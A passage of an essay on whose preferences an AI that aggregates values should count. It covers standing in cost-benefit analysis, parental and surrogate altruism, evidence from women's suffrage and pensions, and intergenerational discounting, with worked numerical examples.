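| Parents' private values | 0 | No |
| Parents' private and altruistic values | 60 | No |
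| Child's and parents' private values | 100 | Yes |
| All of these values | 160 | Yes |

An analyst who gives only adults standing and then follows Bergstrom's rule values the playground at nothing. Counting the parents' concern is clearly better, but the total is still 20 short. Another relative who cared as much as the parents would bring it to 90, and the playground would pass, though it would be worth no more to the child. Counting both the child and her parents' concern would overvalue the playground, and the analyst would approve it even if it cost 120.

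Johansson's remedy would make things worse here. If the analyst tells the parents that their daughter will pay her full 100, each of them will report a value of zero. That is correct as long as the analyst also counts the 100. If the survey leaves the child out, the remedy removes the 60 points that were her only representation.

Passing the test doesn't settle who should pay. If each parent pays 40, each is 10 worse off, even counting their pleasure in the child's enjoyment. Everyone gains only if more than 50 of the cost comes from money the parents would otherwise have spent on the child. Bergstrom quotes the economist John Hicks's 1939 complaint that reformers had often failed to compensate the people who lost out, so that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". The town may still be right to build the playground and charge the parents, but the reason would be what it owes the child.

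When the private test leaves someone out, it can also approve a project that makes someone it counts worse off. Suppose a project costs 10, is worth 8 each to A and B, and would harm E, who is left out, by 10. The private values add up to 16, so the project passes. But A cares about E at 0.8 and therefore loses 8 when E is harmed. Even if B pays 8, the most B can pay without losing, A has to pay the other 2 and ends up 2 worse off. No division of the cost can protect both A and B. Bergstrom's proof doesn't cover this case because it requires that nobody's private utility falls, and this project lowers E's.

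Economists sometimes use a parent's valuation for a child. Bergstrom mentions studies that asked parents what they would pay to spare their children particular illnesses. A parent could estimate, as a proxy, what relief is worth to the child, or could give the 30 that it is worth to the parent. The survey may not show which of these the parent did.

*Quantifying the Altruism Value for a Rare Pediatric Disease* (2025) isolates altruism better by surveying American adults who didn't intend to have children. They valued a hypothetical treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe childhood disease, at $80 a year. They had little reason to expect that they or any future child would need the treatment, so nearly all of this value presumably reflected concern for other people. If that concern is purely altruistic, an analyst who has already counted what the treatment is worth to the patients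 should leave the $80 out of the total.

### Who has standing?

Economists have argued little about whom to include in cost-benefit analysis. Whittington and MacRae started a short debate in 1986 by complaining that analysts had neglected the question. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals.

Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, thought economists could resolve several of these cases by examining the basic value assumptions behind the method. But those assumptions can lead to different answers. If the purpose is to find out whether those who gain could compensate those who lose, a child who gains or loses should count, but if value means what someone would pay, it is unclear how to count a child who has no money.

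Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, argued that questions of standing are no different from questions of rights, and that cost-benefit analysis rests partly on the law. This could explain why an analyst might ignore a thief's enjoyment of a stolen car. It also seems to give standing to the child in the playground example, since children have legal rights even though they can't vote. But the law can be wrong about who has rights. An analyst who followed the law in a slave state would have counted slaves only as far as free people cared about them.

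Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defended a much harsher rule, which judges policies by whether they increase a society's wealth, measured by what people are willing and able to pay. He thought this avoided a problem for utilitarians, who have to decide whether foreigners, the unborn and animals count. If animals count, for example, a utilitarian might have to excuse a driver who killed a child to save two sheep. *Monsters, Markets, and Running Over Children (Efficiently!)* (2026) explains that under Posner's rule, animals count only to the extent that they increase wealth.

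Posner accepted a similar consequence of his rule, that people who can't earn enough for a minimum decent standard of living have no say in how society uses its resources "unless they are part of the utility function of someone who has wealth". *Monsters, Markets, and Running Over Children (Efficiently!)* finds this no less troubling than the utilitarianism that Posner called monstrous.

Under Posner's rule, a playground for a child with no money is worth only 60, so the town doesn't build it. If her parents became richer, they might be willing to pay 50 each, and the town would then build the same playground. The result therefore depends on the parents' wealth as well as their love for her, and an orphan would depend on a rich stranger who cared about her.

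An AI that added up utilities instead of dollars wouldn't neglect a poor adult in this way if the adult had standing. But it would treat anyone without standing much as Posner treats the penniless.

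## Do carers want what the people they care for want?

In most of the examples so far, A has wanted for E what E would want. The idea that a designer can rely on this is much older than AI. In his essay "Government" (1820), the British philosopher James Mill argued that representative government works only if the voters' interests match those of the whole community. But he didn't think everyone needed a vote. He wrote that people whose interests are "indisputably included" in those of others "may be struck off without inconvenience" (passage reproduced by the publisher Liberty Fund). He thought this applied to children, because of their parents, and to women, because the interests of "almost all" of them were involved in those of a father or husband. As worded, his argument doesn't cover a widow whose father is dead, but he would have denied her a vote too.

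William Thompson wrote a book in reply to that paragraph, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825). In its full title, he accuses men of keeping women in political "and thence in civil and domestic, slavery". "Thence" means that women's position at home results from their exclusion from politics. If the law gives a husband power over his wife, he has a reason to keep that law, and she has no vote to change it. Leaving someone out can therefore create the conflict of interest that Mill thought was absent.

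The title page names only Thompson, but he considered the text his and Anna Wheeler's joint property, according to Duke University Libraries' *Anna Wheeler*, which describes her as one of the first women to lecture publicly on women's rights.

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked Mill's essay in 1829. He wrote that everyone would call it nonsense to defend monarchy by saying that a king's interest is involved in his people's, and that Mill's claim about women was no better. He asked whether a Turk had the same interest as the girls in his harem. He allowed that a respectable Englishman might have the same interest as his wife, but only because a man who loves his wife enjoys seeing her pleased, and a man who doesn't still cares what the neighbors think. Mill's case against kings and aristocrats assumed that people with power use it for themselves. Macaulay asked why, if men's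 kindness was enough to protect women, a monarch's kindness wouldn't protect everyone else.

Macaulay's question applies to any rule that gives only some people standing and relies on them to look after the rest. How well they do so is an empirical question.

### When American women began to vote

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so researchers can compare child mortality before and after. The economist Grant Miller did this in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). He found that it fell by 8 to 15 percent once women could vote, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

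The explanation seems to be public health spending. Miller (2006) estimated in an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, that state and local governments raised this spending by roughly 20 percent. They paid for campaigns that taught families to boil milk and water, wash their hands and keep meat cold. Deaths fell only from the leading infectious diseases of childhood, such as diphtheria, as one would expect if the campaigns were responsible.

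Politicians acted before they knew how women would vote. In 1921, just after the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationally, Congress gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years. Miller quotes a historian who thought Congress did this mainly out of "fear of being punished at the polls".

Fathers could already vote, and most presumably cared whether their children caught diphtheria. But if women had been divided over policy in the same proportions as men, their votes would have enlarged each side by the same proportion and changed nothing. Miller's result is therefore evidence, against Mill, that men's votes hadn't fully represented what women wanted and hadn't done all they could for children.

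Miller found no sign that states gave women the vote when they were already becoming better places for children. Child mortality wasn't changing unusually just before the laws passed, and suffrage had a similar effect in states that chose it and states that had it imposed on them.

The study can't show what individual men wanted. They may have cared less about children's health, or cared just as much but not known that boiling milk could help. The study also doesn't test whether mothers wanted what their children wanted, because survival is one of the few things we can be confident a small child needs without asking the child.

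Schooling also improved. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, used the censuses of 1940, 1950 and 1960 to compare people who were 15 or younger when their state gave women the vote with people who were older. White children in the South who grew up entirely under women's suffrage got about one more year of education, on top of an average of 8. Black children across the country got 0.9 more, on top of an average of 5.2.

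The black children's gain is surprising, since literacy tests, poll taxes and fear of retribution kept most black women in the South from voting. Their children had to rely largely on what white women wanted. Kose and colleagues mention that black women's organizations occasionally persuaded white women's organizations to ask for money for black children, and that officials may also have passed on part of any new money out of habit. Other people's concern did help these children, but their schools gained less than white schools did. When local education spending in the South grew by 10 percent, spending grew by 10 percent at white schools and by 5.2 to 6.3 percent at black schools. Southern black children got more schooling but didn't go on to earn more, perhaps because their schools were poor and employers discriminated against them.

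### Which parent?

Mill wrote as though a child's parents shared one set of interests. Similarly, economists often treated a family as if it had a single set of preferences. If that were true, it wouldn't matter which parent received the family's money, because either parent would spend it the same way.

The British government unintentionally tested this in the late 1970s, when it replaced a tax allowance that mostly raised fathers' take-home pay with a cash benefit for mothers. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) used the government's Family Expenditure Survey to compare household spending before and after the change. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing. Later household-level data covering many more goods gave similar results, and married couples without children showed no such shift.

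Clothing is a narrow measure, and these figures don't show whether the children liked what their mothers bought. Mothers may also have spent the money on children partly because the government called it a child benefit. But the family's preferences still appeared to depend on who held the money.

South Africa made a larger change in the early 1990s, when it extended its old-age pension to most of the black population. The monthly payment was about twice the rural median income per person, and more than a quarter of black children under five lived with someone who received it. Women could claim it at 60 and men at 65.

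*Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (Duflo, 2003) used a 1993 survey of 9,000 households in which interviewers weighed and measured the young children. Families with a pensioner were already poorer than others, so Duflo controlled for the presence of older people not yet old enough to claim. A pension paid to a woman raised girls' weight for their height by 1.19 standard deviations, enough to move a girl from the middle of a well-nourished population to about the 88th percentile. It had no significant effect on boys, and pensions paid to men had no significant effect on girls or boys.

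The comparison between men's and women's pensions is less certain than it sounds. Far fewer children lived with a man old enough to claim a pension, and the margin of error on the estimated effect of men's pensions on girls is wide enough to include a gain as large as the one from women's pensions. Duflo's second method, which compared the heights of older and younger children, gave much the same pattern, which makes the difference more believable.

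In *Endogenous Coresidence and Program Incidence*, Hamoudi and Thomas found that pensioners became more likely to live with adults who were shorter and less educated. A pension can't change an adult's height or schooling, so it must have changed who lived together. Some of the difference between households may therefore also reflect who moved in.

Still, several studies have found that the pension money helped children, particularly when a woman received it. In an earlier working paper, *Pension Income and the Well-being of Children and Grandchildren* (2005), Hamoudi and Thomas concluded from this research that South African households don't allocate resources as if they had a single set of preferences. *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation* finds that children were less deprived where a pension gave women more say in household decisions.

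The designer of an AI therefore can't tell how well a child is represented just from knowing that the parents have standing. The AI might give more weight to whichever parent earns more or uses it more, and the child would gain or lose depending on which parent that was. Even a devoted carer may not help every child equally. The grandmothers' pensions did a lot for girls and little for boys, and we wouldn't have guessed that from the grandmothers' standing alone.

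### Do relatives know what someone wants?

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors in most American states ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. This is proxy representation, because the relative is supposed to report the patient's wishes rather than their own. Carers have about as good a chance of being accurate here as in any other setting.

Researchers test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes by describing an imaginary illness to the patient, asking which treatments the patient would want, and separately asking the relative to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios. The relatives were right 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing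 at random between yes and no. People the patients had chosen to decide for them were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed.

Later work has found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports a median of 71 percent, with the middle half of the results between 64 and 75 percent.

Talking more may not help families judge what the person they care for wants. Shalowitz's review found no benefit from earlier conversations about treatment, though a 1994 study of 50 pairs, included in the dementia review, did find one. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that such conversations may mainly make relatives less likely to say they don't know, which would make them more confident without making them more accurate.

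Average accuracy can also hide the cases that matter most. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study of strokes with the same main title as the 2006 review, asked 200 patients and their relatives about imaginary treatment decisions. Overall, the relatives agreed with the patients 76.5 percent of the time. The table shows how often relatives recognized a less common preference in three of the four decisions.

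| Less common preference | Overall agreement | Patients who had this preference | Relatives of those patients who predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a clot-dissolving drug | 96% | 5 | 1 |
| Have the clot removed instead of taking the drug | 87% | 19 | 2 |
| Join a standard clinical trial instead of simply taking the drug | 74% | 43 | 9 |

Relatives predicted well when the patient wanted what most patients wanted, but they missed four of the five people who would have refused the drug and 17 of the 19 who would have chosen the procedure. Someone who always predicted the most common answer would have been right 97.5, 90.5 and 78.5 percent of the time on the three decisions, more often than the relatives on each.

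Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tried a similar idea on a larger scale in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, using a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. It uses no information about the patient's character, religion or past. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and patients' relatives in 78.4 percent of the same cases.

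These studies all use hypothetical illnesses, because patients in a coma can't say what they want. A patient might choose differently when the illness is real, and Shalowitz and colleagues point out that relatives might predict less accurately under stress. But a rule this crude could surely be improved. An AI that had read a patient's letters and knew what thousands of similar people had chosen would probably predict the patient's wishes better than many families do.

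### Knowing and still disagreeing

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. The interviewers asked them about software that would predict what the patient wanted. Twenty-one liked the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use it because they decided according to the patient's best interests, whatever the patient would have chosen. A common view was that relatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Earlier research had found strong support for such software among patients.

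Twenty-six interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. But *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which family members predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. So relatives may get some predictions wrong because they are judging what would be good for the patient, not because they don't know what the patient wants.

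Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, tested this kind of concern by letting people donate either money or nicotine patches to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for patches, but less than they cost in a shop. For example, if patches cost $100 and were worth $60 to him, he would rather have the $100.

Donors who could give only patches gave 40 percent more on average than donors who could give only money. When donors could choose between the two, more than 90 percent of donations were patches. Jacobsson and colleagues got similar results in three further experiments, in which they changed the description of the choice, replaced money with food stamps, or replaced patches with exercise.

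This experiment is strong evidence that many people's kindness is paternalistic, at least about health. Economists would therefore count some of this kindness even when the recipient has standing, for the reasons Jones-Lee gave. The experiment isn't evidence that the donors were wrong, since a smoker may be glad years later that someone gave him patches, and a donor may reasonably care more about his lungs than about what he would buy today. Nor can it show how a mother would treat her son, whom she has known all his life and who can argue with her. Whether or not the donors were right, the patient would have been better off by his own judgment if they had given him the money.

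### What an AI could correct

A capable AI could fix some of these problems by giving carers better information. Suppose E is old and ill, and the AI must arrange care at home or in a hospital. E would value home at 10 and the hospital at 4. A's concern for E still has a weight of 0.8. The table shows how much A's concern adds for each option in three cases.

| | Home | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongly thinks E values home at 2 and the hospital at 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
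| The AI corrects A's mistake | 8 | 3.2 |
| A knows what E wants but puts E's safety first | 1 | 6 |

In the top row, A wants E to have whatever E wants but is mistaken about what that is. Once A learns the truth, A's concern favors home. In the bottom row, A already knows what E wants but thinks safety matters more. I assumed figures that reflect this. An AI that adds up what A wants will send E to the hospital.

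More love from relatives wouldn't help E get home. If a second relative felt as A does in the bottom row, the hospital's lead would grow from 6 against 1 to 12 against 2. Even giving E standing wouldn't be full protection. With E's own 10 for home and 4 for the hospital included, home would win 11 to 10 if A were the only relative with an opinion, but lose 16 to 12 if a second relative felt the same way. To be sure of going home, E would need both standing and a rule like Dworkin's that ignores what the relatives want for E.

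The two kinds of disagreement can overlap. A may put safety first because A overestimates the danger of the stairs at home, and an accurate figure might change A's mind. Some paternalism comes from factual mistakes like this. But the relatives who rejected prediction software weren't asking for a better estimate of the patient's wishes, so having one would have made no difference to them.

We can't tell from A's choice alone whether A is mistaken about what E wants or is being protective, because A would choose the hospital either way. The AI could find out by telling A what E wants and seeing whether A changes their mind, but it would have to know E's wishes already. That weakens one of the main excuses for leaving E out, which is that nobody can tell what E wants. An AI that knows E's wishes well enough to correct A could include them in the sum directly.

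### Children whose parents have standing

Much of this evidence supports Baum's suggestion that excluding children may not make a huge difference if their parents have standing. American mothers voted in ways that kept children alive, and British mothers spent more on their children's clothes when they had more money. A parent who loves a small child and wants it to be healthy probably represents it well on most questions about milk, clinics and schools.

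Some children don't meet the condition about parents, though, because they have no parents or have parents who neglect or mistreat them. Even in Duflo's survey, where most of the children had a grandparent at home, 18 percent of those living with a woman of pension age had no mother in the household and 67 percent had no father. Those grandmothers could stand in for absent parents, but a child in an institution may have nobody to do so. Under a rule that counts only adults, such a child is represented only by whatever concern strangers have for orphans in general.

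Other children have loving parents who lack standing themselves. This was true of Southern black children after 1920, when the same devices kept most of their mothers and many of their fathers from voting. If a national AI left out undocumented residents, their children would lose their best advocates. Under Baum's condition, such exclusions would hurt both the parents and their children, whereas the difference between an orphan and a citizen's child would only be a matter of luck.

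People usually justify excluding children from elections by saying that children lack the intellectual and moral capacity to choose between candidates. This may be a good reason not to ask a three-year-old about tax policy, but it doesn't justify giving the child's interests no weight, because somebody else could state them, as a relative does for an unconscious patient. The argument is much weaker for a 17-year-old, who is less than a year away from voting in most countries and may disagree with both parents.

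Baum thinks that young people's greater acceptance of gay, bisexual and transgender people hardly matters for the AI in a self-driving car, but could matter for one that talks to people on social media or for a security robot that enforces proper behavior in public. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to tell his family that he is gay. If the chatbot's values come from adults alone, and his parents love him and think he should keep quiet, their concern for him makes the chatbot more likely to discourage him. Some people have proposed representing children by giving parents extra votes, but that would make this worse, because his parents would use his vote to support keeping quiet. An orphan of the same age would have nobody to represent him, but he might get better advice on this question.

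## Can living people's concern stand in for future generations?

If an AI counts only the preferences of living people, people born a century from now get whatever the living want for them, and they can't argue with anyone alive today. Some economists think a democracy should also count only the living. Baum quotes Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 took it as axiomatic that democratic policy reflects the preferences only of people who are "presently members of the body politic".

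Marglin thought a government should care about future people exactly as much as its living citizens do. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) lists the economists Otto Eckstein and Joe Bain on Marglin's side. It lists Frank Ramsey, Arthur Pigou, Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow among those who wanted to count future generations directly.

The best argument for Marglin's view is that officials should not replace citizens' values with their own. They would do so if they gave future generations' welfare equal weight when citizens give their grandchildren's welfare half the weight of their own. William Nordhaus made this complaint about Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy, which barely discounted future welfare. Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting* quotes Nordhaus's remark that Stern was "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

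Paternalism means overriding people for their own good. Here the officials would be protecting somebody else, so this isn't an objection to paternalism, although economists often call it one. Similarly, a law against dumping waste in a river isn't paternalistic towards the people upstream, because it protects the people downstream.

Marglin's view is also fairly recent among economists. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, shows that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham knew that people prefer the present, and saw this as a reason for governments to resist the preference. Hume wrote that no quality in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than this preference. Much of this was about people who neglect their own futures, but Hume also noticed that we sympathize less with people who are remote from us, and thought we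 should correct for this when we judge anyone's character.

### Heads of families

The philosopher John Rawls faced the problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would agree on behind a veil of ignorance. The parties to the agreement all belong to one generation, though they don't know which. They can't change what earlier generations saved for them, so if they care only about themselves, they will agree to save nothing for later generations.

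Rawls included future generations in his theory of justice by assuming that the parties who choose its principles care about their descendants. He suggested thinking of the parties as heads of families, and added that everyone in the next generation must have somebody in the present one who cares about them. Future people are therefore represented indirectly, through the parties' concern for them, and the second assumption ensures that nobody in the next generation is left out.

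Jane English objected to this device in "Justice between Generations" (1977). If heads of families make the agreement, nobody asks whether families treat their own members justly. James Mill had skipped the same question when he let husbands represent their wives. English also thought Rawls didn't need the assumption, because the parties could instead choose a rule for saving that they would want earlier generations to have followed too.

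Rawls adopted this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993), crediting English along with Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit. Anyone who proposes saving nothing must now accept that their own ancestors saved nothing, which could leave them very poor, so even a selfish person has a reason to want a decent rate of saving. In this later version, future people are protected because any of the parties might be one of them, and their protection no longer depends on anyone loving them.

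### How quickly the weight falls

An AI that counts only the living has to rely on their actual concern, so it matters how far that concern reaches. Suppose each generation's total utility is its own private utility plus b times the total utility of the next generation:

U_t = v_t + b U_(t+1)

Call the living generation 0. Substituting each generation's equation into the one before gives

U_0 = v_0 + b v_1 + b² v_2 + b³ v_3 + …

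If the AI counts only the living, generation t therefore has a weight of b^t.

Now suppose the AI counts every generation from the present onwards and adds up their total utilities equally. Generation t gets 1 from its own claim, b from its parents' concern, b² from its grandparents', and so on back to b^t from us. Its weight is

1 + b + b² + … + b^t = (1 − b^(t+1)) / (1 − b)

The table shows both sets of weights when b is 0.7.

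| Generation | Only the living count | Everyone from now on counts |
|---|---|---|
| The living | 1 | 1 |
| Their children | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Their grandchildren | 0.49 | 2.19 |
| Fifth generation ahead | 0.17 | 2.94 |
| Tenth generation ahead | 0.03 | 3.27 |

In the town that had to choose between a clinic and a road, E needed a weight of 0.5 to get the clinic. Suppose A's concern for descendants is multiplied by 0.7 with each generation, while B still cares about nobody. If E is A's child, E's weight is 0.7 and the clinic wins by 11 to 9, but if E is A's grandchild, the weight falls to 0.49 and the road wins by 9 to 8.9.

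The left-hand column gives alarming results for harm that starts late. If buried waste will leak ten generations from now, the AI will refuse to bury it only if the damage is at least about 35 times as large as the benefit to the living. Baum notes that Earth should stay habitable for on the order of a few billion years, but however long humanity lasts, the weights of all future generations add up to no more than 0.7 / (1 − 0.7), or about 2.33. The AI would therefore take one point from every later generation forever if the living gained 2.5 points.

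Even these weights would vanish after the first generation if parents cared only about their children's private utility.

Economists usually express such weights as a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value in today's decisions. With generations 30 years apart, a b of 0.7 means discounting future welfare by about 1.2 percent a year. Governments often apply higher rates to money, partly because they expect future people to be richer and so to benefit less from an extra dollar. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) points out that such rates reflect expected investment returns and growth as well as fairness between generations. Robinson reports that American federal agencies had to use 10 percent, at which a benefit a century away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of the same benefit today.

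### Why later people seem to get too much

The right-hand column of the table looks unfair in the other direction. The fifth generation ahead counts nearly three times as much as the living, only because more people will have lived before it and cared about it. Dworkin would surely have called this double counting.

Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, shows that the imbalance comes from starting the count today. The living also had parents who cared about them, and grandparents who cared about those parents. If the AI also counts the concern of past generations, going back indefinitely, every generation gets the same weight, 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 and so on, which is about 3.33. The living and the fifth generation ahead then count equally, as they would if the AI ignored altruism and gave each generation a weight of 1.

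Eden's proof requires population to grow at a constant rate, which it hasn't done. But Eden tested the result with realistic population figures and found that altruism between generations still made a negligible difference.

Many people will find it odd that this route to equality requires counting what the dead wanted. Eden's defense depends on what utility is. If it means having one's preferences satisfied, a grandmother's wish for her grandchildren can still come true after her death. If it means experience, nothing we do now can affect her, but a planner who had promised her a good future for her grandchildren, partly so that she could enjoy the prospect, would still have a reason to keep the promise. An AI that dropped everyone's wishes at death would lose this symmetry, because the living would be the only generation without extra weight from their ancestors.

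Eden concludes that economists may not need to settle whether altruism between generations should count, since the answer hardly affects the ranking of policies. As with Ng's rule, this is true only because the sum already includes future people. If the AI counts only the living, ignoring altruism cuts the fifth generation's weight from 0.17 to zero.

### Adding to what people already give

A planner who rejects Marglin's view can avoid counting future people at full weight on top of everyone's concern for them. In the example with b at 0.7, the planner can count the living fully and give the total utility of each later generation a weight of 0.3. The children then get 0.7 through their parents' concern and 0.3 directly from the planner. The grandchildren get 0.49 through the living, 0.21 through their parents' 0.3, and 0.3 directly. Every generation's weights add up to 1.

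The same method works for a planner who does want to discount. To make each generation count for 0.9 of the one before, the planner gives the children a direct weight of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, the grandchildren 0.18, and so on. Positive weights can't produce a factor of 0.6, because the living already give their children 0.7. That would take a negative weight, which counts gains in the children's welfare against a policy. Any positive direct weight for future people therefore gives the planner a lower discount rate than the living have.

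*Inequality and social discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) shows how much the outcome can change when a planner gives future generations a little direct weight. In the model, people's needs vary in ways that only they can observe. The planner would like to give more to families in greater need but must discourage others from pretending to need more, so a family that takes more now has to accept less later. If the planner's goal includes only the first generation's welfare, it is efficient to pass these penalties and rewards on to descendants forever. Inequality then grows without limit, and everyone's consumption eventually falls towards zero.

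In Farhi and Werning's model, every parent cares about their children, but this concern fades for more distant descendants. A planner who counts only the founding generation's welfare will sacrifice remote descendants to give the founders better insurance. When Farhi and Werning gave later generations some weight of their own, even weight that shrank towards zero over time, consumption settled into a stable pattern and no family stayed in misery permanently.

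### Whose patience?

In Farhi and Werning's model, all families discount the future at the same rate. Real people's rates differ, so an AI that counts only the living has to combine them.

Suppose one person gives the next generation a weight of 0.5, another gives it 0.9, and each multiplies by their own factor again for every later generation. The AI averages their weights, so the children get 0.7 and the grandchildren get 0.53, the average of 0.25 and 0.81. In the AI's plan, the grandchildren count for about 0.76 as much as the children. Once the children are the living generation, the AI averages again and gives the grandchildren a weight of only 0.7. Even if nobody's preferences have changed, the AI will break its earlier plan and spend some of what it had reserved for the grandchildren.

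Feng and Ke describe a general result of this kind. A planner that discounts at a constant rate and always agrees with the living when they are unanimous will almost always have to copy one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. So an AI that follows Marglin's view either goes back on its plans or follows only one person's preferences.

Feng and Ke's solution is to require the planner to agree with people only when everyone alive and everyone yet to be born prefers the same policy. If the living all want to ruin the environment for their own benefit, the planner no longer has to go along with it. Feng and Ke prove that a planner can meet this weaker condition, discount at a constant rate and still give some weight to every person in every generation.

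The condition limits which discount rates are acceptable. If people have the same tastes but differ in patience, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient person. When people's tastes also differ, as they nearly always do, the planner has to be more patient in the long run than the most patient person, for much the same reason that a factor of 0.6 was impossible above. A patient woman gives her own descendants a certain weight, and because nobody else wants quite the same things as her family, nobody else's impatience can offset it.

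Feng and Ke take this as support for a discount rate near zero. That is a strong conclusion to base on the preferences of the most patient person in the world, since one unusual person who cares about the year 5000 nearly as much as about today would determine the rate for everybody. Someone who already believes that future people's welfare matters as much as ours won't object, but they don't need the theorem to justify a near-zero rate.

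### Planners who may change their minds

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) derives agreement on a long-run discount rate in another way. Millner's planners disagree about how to value the future, but each admits their view may change. They therefore give some weight to judgments they might make later, including ones they now reject.

Suppose one planner gives next year's welfare a weight of 0.95 and another gives it 0.99. If neither ever changes its weight, a year a century from now counts for 0.006 for the first planner and 0.37 for the second. Now suppose that each judges next year's welfare by an equal mixture of both views, expects next year's planners to do the same, and so on. After the first year, both planners' weights are multiplied each year by the average factor, 0.97. A year a century from now then counts for 0.047 for the first planner and 0.049 for the second.

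*Non-paternalistic social discounting*, an earlier draft of Millner's paper, uses the same mathematics to model respect for other experts' opinions. It also proves that if each planner gives only a tiny weight to opposing views, the long-run discount rate they agree on approaches the most patient planner's rate. *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022) applies the idea to the social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra ton of emissions. Allowing for a change of view once every 40 years narrows the range of recommended values by a factor of five.

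Millner's planners still don't give future people any weight of their own. They give weight to the opinions about future people that they or their successors might come to hold. Someone born in 2150 benefits if those opinions are generous. If the two planners had started with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, they would have agreed just as fully to ignore her.

### What people won't do alone

So far the value of b has been assumed. A machine like Russell's would have to learn it from what people do, and the obvious evidence is how much they save for their heirs. Marglin and the economist Amartya Sen found a reason to think this evidence understates how much people care. Sen called it the isolation paradox and returned to it in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967).

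Suppose each of 100 people can save one point, which gives their own child two. Each person values a point for their own child at 0.4, a point for another adult at 0.15 and a point for another adult's child at 0.1. Someone who saves alone loses 1 and gains 0.8, so nobody saves voluntarily. If a law makes everyone save, each person also gains 0.2 from the benefit to each other family's child and loses 0.15 from the parent's sacrifice. Each person's total is then −1 + 0.8 + 99 × 0.05, or 4.75, so all 100 would vote for the law.

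In this example, people save on their own only when the child gains at least 2.5 points for each point given up. A machine watching them would infer that they give the next generation a weight of 0.4. Yet they would support a law at any return above about 1.54, which corresponds to a weight of 0.65.

Caring about other people's children doesn't always produce the paradox. *Cross-dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje, 2020) gives Sen's condition for it, which is that people favor the present generation over the next more strongly within their own family than in other families. Here the ratio is 1 to 0.4 in their own family and 0.15 to 0.1 in others. If they valued other people's children at 0.06 instead of 0.1, the two ratios would be equal, and they would want a law to set the same saving rate they would choose for themselves.

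Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) describes the isolation paradox as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each does better by not saving, even if everybody else saves. Sen contrasted it with an assurance problem, where people are happy to save as long as all the others do. An AI could solve an assurance problem by giving people reliable information about one another. This wouldn't help in the isolation paradox, because a person who learns that everyone else is saving still prefers not to.

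Nesje extends Sen and Marglin's model from two generations to an endless series and estimates the size of the error. Nordhaus had derived a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year on future welfare from market returns. The table shows how that rate changes if people's concern for the next generation is somewhat greater than their saving implies, because they also care about other families' descendants. The last two columns convert the rates into weights, again assuming 30-year generations.

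| Concern that saving doesn't reveal | Yearly rate | Weight of next generation | Weight of fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 10 percent more | 1.2% | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 20 percent more | 0.9% | 0.76 | 0.26 |

Nesje chose the 10 and 20 percent as illustrations, so the 0.9 percent is not a measurement. But a modest amount of hidden concern more than doubles the weight of the fifth generation. Some of that concern may not be selfless, since our descendants will marry into other families, and we don't know which.

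Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, objected that a government should use the market rate whether or not the paradox exists, if nothing else distorts the market. Nesje's figures do leave out the possibility that people may save less for their heirs when the government invests on their behalf. But this dispute is about which rate a government should apply to its projects. An AI could still misjudge how much people care about future generations if it looked only at their savings.

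### Learning from conduct

Baum discusses "bottom-up" designs, in which an AI picks up its ethics from the people it deals with, roughly as a child does. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers, for example, would probably learn to drive fast, because a passenger who chooses the slow setting arrives late and makes almost no difference to the climate. The same passengers might vote for a rule that slowed every car, but the AI would never learn of that preference, because no passenger chooses for all the cars at once.

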